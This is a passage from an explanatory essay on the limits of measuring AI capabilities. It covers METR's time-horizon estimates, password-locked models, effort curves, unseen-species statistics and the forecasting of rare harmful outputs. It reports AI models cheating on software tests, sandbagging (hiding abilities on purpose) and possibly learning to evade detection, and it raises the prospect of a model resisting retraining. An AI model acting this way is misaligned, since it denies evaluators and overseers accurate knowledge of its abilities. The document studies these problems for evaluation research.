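The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. To see why it matters how cheating is counted, suppose a model solves 6 of 20 long tasks honestly, cheats on 8 and fails 6. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Without cheating, its rate would be somewhere in that range, because it might have solved any number of the 8 honestly.

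Discarding the 8 tasks gives 6 out of 12, or 50%, which is a fair estimate only if those 8 were no harder for the model than the other 12. If the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, 50% is too high. Discarding attempts also loses scarce data. METR was left with no results for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

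METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. Counting cheating as failure gives the most cautious figure, but even that can be too high if some cheating goes undetected. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might get a different result from the same model.

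### Too few hard tasks

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The new suite has 31 tasks that take a person at least 8 hours, up from 14 (METR, 2026). Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

Five tasks of a given length can't establish much about a very capable model. A model that solves all five could still have a true success rate as low as 55% on tasks of that length, since a model with that rate would solve all five about one time in 20 (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). Its true rate could also be 100%, and its time horizon might then be many times longer than any task in the suite.

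When an AI model fails few tasks, the estimate of its time horizon also depends more on the statistical model used. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, the estimated time horizons of recent AI models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier ones changed less.

METR has since added harder tasks. The title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that they are getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks should take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, models had to design tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

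A high score on tasks that a computer can check gives a lower bound on how well a model can do that kind of work, but not other kinds. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those agents presumably used models at least as capable as Sol. But even METR's lowest estimate for Sol, a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person 11.3 hours, implies a success rate above 50% on tasks of eight hours or less. The two sets of tasks are too different for either figure to disprove the other, but METR's figure would have been wrong as a minimum for research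 at OpenAI.

### What testers have access to

Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks, with ten business days of access through an API, a connection that lets a tester's software send requests to the model. One of Astra's Erdős solutions took 84 hours of working time, so two weeks can be too short to notice a fault in the harness, fix it and rerun a long test.

Safeguards are a more basic obstacle to measuring what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies Sol as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and OpenAI released it with safeguards for those risks. For its evaluation, METR had both the final model and what it calls a "railfree" version. Someone who tests only the public version measures the model and its safeguards together. The result is appropriate for studying what ordinary customers can do,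 but it can greatly understate what the model itself can do.

Refusals can have a large effect even on harmless questions, as they did on Claude Sonnet 4's score in Li's test of factual recall.

A tester who can't fine-tune a model (train it further) also lacks one of the strongest ways to draw out what it can do. METR's list of what OpenAI provided for Sol includes access to the model's raw reasoning but not fine-tuning.

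### Models with a known hidden ability

Normally nobody knows how much of a model's ability a test has missed. Researchers can create cases where they do know, by training a model to withhold an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The score with the password then serves as the true value, and other researchers try to reach it without the password:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with password − locked score)

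Suppose a model scores 60% with the password and 20% without it. If better prompts raise the score without the password to 30%, they recover a quarter of the hidden ability, while fine-tuning that raises it to 58% recovers 95%.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to fully recover abilities locked behind a password. Training on one kind of task often unlocked other kinds too, even those with different passwords. Rewarding the model for answers that scored well, which requires no demonstrations, also often worked but was less reliable.

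Prompting has a more mixed record. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues used prompts to recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on their most resistant models.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which hid abilities, and a second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Prompting did not reliably restore the hidden abilities, but training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored full performance. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in score after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model was hiding abilities.

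That last result may be the most useful for studying ordinary shortfalls, because it shows that a model can underperform without concealing anything and that a little training may fix this. One demonstration is unlikely to teach a difficult skill from scratch, so most of the improvement presumably comes from ability the model already had.

In other respects, locked models are a poor guide to the usual problem. Fine-tuning can remove a lock, but it can't give a model the memory that its harness keeps deleting or the money to finish a proof. The abilities hidden in locked models are also ones that people can demonstrate. If a model had an ability that no available expert could match, testers would have no correct demonstrations to train it on and would have to reward good answers instead, which is less dependable.

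The known value is the model's score with the password under the researchers' own harness and budget, so recovering 100% of it may still fall short of the most the model can do. A capable model that deliberately underperformed might also resist retraining in ways that these models did not.

Testers can look for that kind of concealment more directly if they can read a model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. This check depends on the reasoning being honest. METR's report on Sol warns that future models might show less misbehaviour only because they have learned to evade detection.

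### Scores at increasing effort

Testers without fine-tuning access can still run the same test at several levels of effort and plot the scores. Effort can mean thinking time, money or the number of attempts. If the curve is still rising at the highest level tested, the score there is probably too low. If it has levelled off, the tester may conclude that the model has reached its limit, but Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how wrong that can be:

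| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, from medium effort upwards, successive increases in reasoning effort raised Astra's score by 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4 points. If each further increase added three-quarters as much as the one before, the score would level off at about 73%. In the other harness, Astra scored more than 96% with no reasoning effort. The curve flattened because of Astra's limits in the standard harness, where extra thinking couldn't make up for the missing memory.

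The right-hand column is flat for a different reason. Astra had nearly reached the top of the scale, so a much more capable model would get about the same score. The differences between rows are small and follow no clear order, so they may be mostly chance.

The curve also needs the right horizontal axis. In the standard harness, the maximum-effort run cost $26,000 and the medium-effort run cost $48,000, so a plot of score against cost would suggest that spending more made Astra worse. Astra also scored twice as high with effort set to none as with effort set to low. A tester who had tried only those two levels might have concluded that thinking didn't help.

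Results can also improve again after a plateau. According to the published costs of all Astra's Erdős solutions, its cheapest solutions to five different problems cost $47, $154, $363, $405 and $617. An observer who doubled the budget from $155 to $310 would have seen no new problems solved, but doubling it again to $620 would have added three. The attempts varied in number and set-up, so these costs do not form a proper effort curve, but a proper curve could show the same gap whenever a test has few problems near the limit of a model's ability.

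A plateau is better evidence when the score is well below the test's maximum and stays there under different harnesses, larger budgets and repeated attempts. Each change that fails to raise the score rules out one explanation for a shortfall. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a less thorough start for its Open Problems benchmark, with four runs per problem and a million output tokens for each, and says Epoch AI hoped to try other elicitation techniques later.

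Even a plateau that persists through all these changes can't rule out concealment. A password-locked model might score equally badly at every level of effort without its password, so its curve would look like that of a model that lacks the ability.

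## Estimating abilities that have not appeared in any sample

More effort can raise a model's score on tasks a tester has already chosen, but the model may also have abilities that nobody has thought to test or that appear too rarely to show up in a few hundred answers. Naturalists have a similar problem with species they haven't caught. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1940s, and they use the number of species caught only once or twice to estimate how many were never caught.

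### Corbet's butterflies and Shakespeare's words

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times and 24 four times. Back in England, he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer, and Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, give the calculation:

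118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + 29 − … − 12 + 6 = 75

To see why the signs alternate, take a species that turns up λ times in an average expedition. If catches are independent, its chance of turning up exactly i times is e^(−λ) × λ^i ÷ i!. Its chance of escaping the first expedition and turning up in a second one, t times as long, is

e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λt)) = e^(−λ) × (λt − (λt)² ÷ 2! + (λt)³ ÷ 3! − …)

Each term on the right is the chance of turning up exactly once, twice or three times in the first expedition, multiplied by t, t² or t³. Let f1 be the number of species that turned up once, f2 the number that turned up twice, and so on. Adding up over all species gives

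expected new species ≈ f1 × t − f2 × t² + f3 × t³ − …

Corbet's question is the case t = 1. The formula requires only his counts, not an assumption about how many species are common or rare.

In 1976 the statisticians Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used the same reasoning to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew. They treated his surviving works as the expedition and the words he used only once as the species that Corbet caught once. They also modified the formula to cover additional samples larger than the original.

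### The chance that the next answer is new

At the other extreme, the second expedition could catch only one butterfly. If the first sample had n observations, t is 1 ÷ n, and every term after the first is negligible. That leaves f1 ÷ n, which *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) points out is the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen.

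There is also a more direct way to derive it. Suppose a tester has sampled 500 answers from a model and found 120 distinct items in them, 40 of which appeared once and 20 twice. Take each answer in turn and pretend that it came last. It would have been new at that point only if its item appears nowhere else in the sample, which is true of 40 answers. So

missing mass ≈ f1 ÷ n = 40 ÷ 500 = 8%

The standard error is roughly √(f1 + 2 × f2) ÷ n, or 1.8 percentage points, so the 90% interval runs from about 5% to 11%.

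Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, worked out exactly how much this simple estimate leaves out. With expected values for the counts,

missing mass = f1 ÷ n − f2 ÷ (number of pairs) + f3 ÷ (number of triples) − … ± remainder

The pairs and triples are all those possible among the n observations. For 500 answers there are 124,750 pairs, so the second term lowers the estimate by only 0.016 percentage points. Only the remainder depends on anything beyond the counts, and it shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

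The main source of error is therefore chance variation in the counts. Lee and Böhme wrote a program that searches for a better formula for each sample, and its formulas had roughly 80% of the Good-Turing estimate's mean squared error. In the example, that would cut the standard error from 1.8 points to about 1.6. But when a few kinds were very common and the sample had only half as many observations as there were kinds, their mean squared error was 3% higher than Good-Turing's.

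### How many kinds are missing

A missing mass of 8% doesn't mean that 8% of the kinds are missing. For the number of kinds, Chao's minimum for overlapping lists has a version for a single large sample:

unseen kinds ≥ f1² ÷ (2 × f2) = 40² ÷ (2 × 20) = 40

If every kind had the same λ, then f1 would be λ times the number of unseen kinds, and 2 × f2 would be λ times f1. Eliminating λ gives the formula. As with lists, the true number of unseen kinds is higher than the estimate if some kinds are rarer than others.

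The model therefore has at least 160 kinds of item, and the tester has seen at most 75% of them, but those kinds account for 92% of its answers. Both figures can be right because the unseen kinds are rare. If there are 40 of them and they share the remaining 8% of answers, they average 0.2% each. But 400 unseen kinds averaging 0.02% each would also make up 8%, and the tester can't rule that out from 500 answers.

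The minimum is itself a rough estimate. It would be 28 with 35 items seen once and 22 seen twice, but 56 with 45 seen once and 18 seen twice.

### Why long extrapolations fail

Corbet's counts give a sensible estimate for another two years of trapping. For another four years, t is 2, so successive terms are multiplied by 2, 4, 8 and so on. The fifteen counts that Orlitsky and colleagues reproduce then give an estimate of 8,388 new species, but the first fourteen alone give −188,220.

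Efron and Thisted's modification reduces these swings by shrinking the later terms. It multiplies the i-th term by the chance of getting at least i heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1 ÷ (t + 1). The analyst chooses k, and the estimate uses only the first k counts. The result is still limited by the information in the sample.

Accuracy starts to suffer as soon as the new sample is larger than the old one. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) describes an "elbow effect" at that point in the best accuracy any method can guarantee. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that the longest reliable extrapolation, measured as the ratio of the new sample's size to the old one's, grows only with the logarithm of the old sample's size, so a larger sample extends the range slowly. For 600,000 observations the natural logarithm is about 13, though this isn't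 a precise cutoff because the proof leaves a constant factor open.

Going further requires an assumption about how rare the rare kinds are. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, follows earlier researchers in assuming a power law, under which there are always more and rarer kinds to find. With S kinds seen so far, the number of new ones is then

S × ((1 + t)^α − 1), where α = f1 ÷ S

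In the example, α is 40 ÷ 120 = 1/3. The alternative is that exactly 40 kinds are missing, all equally common:

| Further answers | t | New kinds if 40 are missing | New kinds under the power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 25 | 31 |
| 1,500 | 3 | 38 | 70 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 40 | 147 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 40 | 439 |

The two assumptions give nearly the same estimate for the next 500 answers, but their estimates for the next 50,000 differ elevenfold. The power law fits these counts less well, since it predicts about 13 items seen twice instead of the observed 20, but chance could produce that difference.

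### How many theorems does a model know?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied these ideas to nine language models with a procedure they call KnowSum. They asked each model 30,000 times for a list of 20 mathematical theorems and 3,000 times for a list of 50 human diseases. A theorem counted only if they found it in Wikipedia or one of two mathematical databases, and a disease only if it matched an entry in the Disease Ontology, a standard catalogue. They treated two names as the same item if both led to the same page or catalogue number. They then counted how often each item appeared and used Efron and Thisted's formula with t = 100 to estimate how many new items would appear in a hundred times as many answers.

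To test the method, they hid part of the data and predicted how many new items it contained. The predictions were close when the hidden part was one, two or three times as large as the rest. The published totals are based on the assumption that the formula still works when the unseen part is a hundred times as large as the data.

| Model | Theorems found | Estimated total | Share found | Diseases found | Estimated total | Share found |
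|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 589 | 1,096 | 54% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 523 | 706 | 74% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
| LLaMA 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% | 1,374 | 3,002 | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% | 859 | 1,276 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 763 | 763 | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% | 213 | 686 | 31% |
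| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% | 193 | 752 | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 298 | 306 | 97% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20 to 50% of what they know, although seven of their nine estimates for theorems are above 50%. They stress that including unseen items can change how models rank. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but its estimated total is lower. They consider this plausible because the newer model had more training data. The two totals differ by only 12%, and the published table gives no error ranges.

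The same method was applied to biomedical questions, with subject keywords as the items. The share found was 20 to 31% when models searched for documents and 10 to 15% when they answered questions. For open-ended requests, such as inventing a use for language models, it was mostly around 23%.

### What happens at a hundred times the sample

The question-answering shares mostly reflect the choice of k. If every item in a sample had appeared exactly once, the formula with t = 100 would give a share of 14.7% for k = 6, 11.6% for k = 8 and 9.5% for k = 10 for any model. The study reports 15% for the two models with k = 6, 12 to 14% for the six with k = 8, and 10% for the one with k = 10. There were only 340 questions, so most keywords had probably appeared only once, and the data contained almost no information about how many were missing.

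The theorem samples are much larger, but k can still matter. Li and colleagues chose k by testing on held-out data and found that their totals changed little when they varied it. They chose t = 100 because the estimates stopped growing at around t = 80. But the formula levels off for any data, because the weight on each count approaches a fixed number that depends only on k as t grows. The plateau therefore doesn't show that the models had run out of theorems. Applied to Corbet's butterflies with t = 100, the formula gives about 260 unseen species for k = 6, 760 for k = 8 and 2,300 for k = 10.

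Some of the published totals are impossible because they are larger for a subset than for the whole group. DeepSeek-V3's estimated total is 241 for theorems but 203 for a broader group of mathematical items that includes theorems, laws, lemmas and other results. Gemini's totals for theorems and the broader group have the same problem, as do Mistral's totals for diseases, which are 1,723 for diseases of particular body parts and 1,276 for diseases of all kinds. This occurs in 3 of 18 comparisons, and the comparisons would not reveal errors in the opposite direction.

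The estimate also magnifies mistakes in checking and grouping. With k = 8 and t = 100, every item that appears once adds about 7.7 to the estimate of unseen items. A misspelled duplicate that appears once and is counted as a separate theorem therefore adds almost nine to the estimated total of seen and unseen theorems. The checks did not exclude everything that wasn't a theorem. One of Mistral's most frequent accepted answers was "List of Theorems", which appeared 574 times.

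### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer may care less about how many kinds of answer are missing than about whether one harmful kind will ever appear. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is 63%, but a test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that a model will produce a behaviour in response to each test query. This probability can be tiny, and the behaviour doesn't have to occur during the test. They then forecast the highest probability among a much larger number of queries.

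The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums. If p is the probability that the worst query in n produces the behaviour, the method assumes that −log p shrinks as a power of n. For example, if p is 10^−6 for the worst query in 100 and 10^−4 for the worst in 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases in n would shrink it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so p for the worst query in 100,000 would be 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test set.

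They tested this with requests for dangerous information, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 later queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% with 900 test queries and 90,000 later ones. Overestimating the risk is usually safer than underestimating it, and the extreme-value method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries.

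Across the 10,000 to 90,000 queries, the average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. But many of the probabilities were so small that even errors this large were small in absolute terms.

Most of these experiments used the model's internal probability for one particular harmful sentence. Outside testers often can't see such probabilities and have to sample many answers to each query instead. A smaller experiment did this with 10,000 queries and at least 100 answers to each. Its forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the worst query's probability would exceed 50%.

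The experiments covered increases of up to three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is an increase of six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but they didn't test it. They also assumed that real queries resemble the test queries, which fails if attackers learn from the model's refusals. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that even harmless rewording can change a query's probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. They also criticise the earlier study's reliance on hand-made substitutes for that probability, such as the probability of the chosen sentence.

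### Where the comparison with species breaks down

Unlike the abundance of Corbet's butterflies, a model's answers depend on how a question is phrased. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions, longer lists and a higher temperature raised both the number of theorems found and the estimated total. Temperature controls how often a model chooses less likely words. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 makes a word that was 100 times less likely than another about 720 times less likely. None of these changes affects what the model has learned, so an estimate of its total knowledge should have stayed the same.

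KnowSum's totals are also weak evidence about which model knows more, because they depend heavily on how varied a model's lists are. Gemini 1.5 Flash named the Pythagorean theorem 30,000 times in 30,000 lists and named only 100 different theorems. LLaMA 3 3B, which is much smaller than the leading models, has an estimated total of 1,331, compared with 201 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 73% on the factual recall test that researchers use to estimate model size, while a typical open model with 3 billion parameters would get about 32%.

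Chao's minimum is more robust to this objection. Anything a model can name in response to one prompt counts toward what it can name across all prompts, so a minimum for one prompt is also a minimum for all prompts together. This requires that the sampled items be genuine and correctly grouped, and that the answers be independent. KnowSum's lists don't fully meet the last condition, because a model that has just named a theorem is unlikely to name it again in the same list. Eriksson recommends treating each list as one draw, and he shows that Good and Toulmin's formula then still works for extrapolations up to the size of the original sample.

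Grouping is a deeper problem, because abilities have no natural unit. Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, points out that data exist only once someone has chosen a unit, an instrument and a rule for what to include. Theorems and diseases have names and catalogues, but nobody has a similar catalogue for hacking or scientific research. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even with theorems, knowing the name isn't the same as understanding the theorem, and that a proof often combines several techniques that are hard to separate.

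In the example with 500 answers, suppose a second tester decides that the 40 items seen once are really 20 items, each in two versions. No item then appears only once, so the estimated missing mass falls from 8% to zero. A third tester who treats every differently worded answer as a separate item would put it at 100%. A claim that testers have seen 75% of a model's abilities therefore has no meaning without a rule for grouping answers. But once a tester has fixed that rule, the prompt and the settings, anyone can check the 8% prediction by sampling another 500 answers.

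The prediction also requires the next answers to come from the same source as the first. Evaluators choose tasks that are interesting, difficult and easy to mark, and after a surprising success they often try similar ones. A missing mass calculated from such tasks therefore reflects the evaluators' choices as much as the model. A random sample of real user requests would be a proper basis for the estimate, but usually only developers have those requests. Even such a sample would show only what users are likely to see, not what a determined expert could get the model to do.

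Abilities can also appear in groups. Eriksson gives the example of animals that all live in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none. A better harness or the right password can reveal many abilities at once. If no sampled answer shows any ability from such a group, the counts, the missing mass and Chao's minimum are the same as if the group did not exist.

Finally, these methods count unseen items but do not measure their importance. Corbet could expect about 75 new species, but he could not predict their wing size from his table. Forecasts of rare behaviour are specific only because a researcher has defined the behaviour in advance. A small missing mass is little reassurance to an observer who wants to know how far the best model is ahead of its test results. If the missing mass is 0.1%, the next million answers from the same source would include about 1,000 of kinds absent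 from the original sample, and any of those could show an ability beyond everything the testers had seen.
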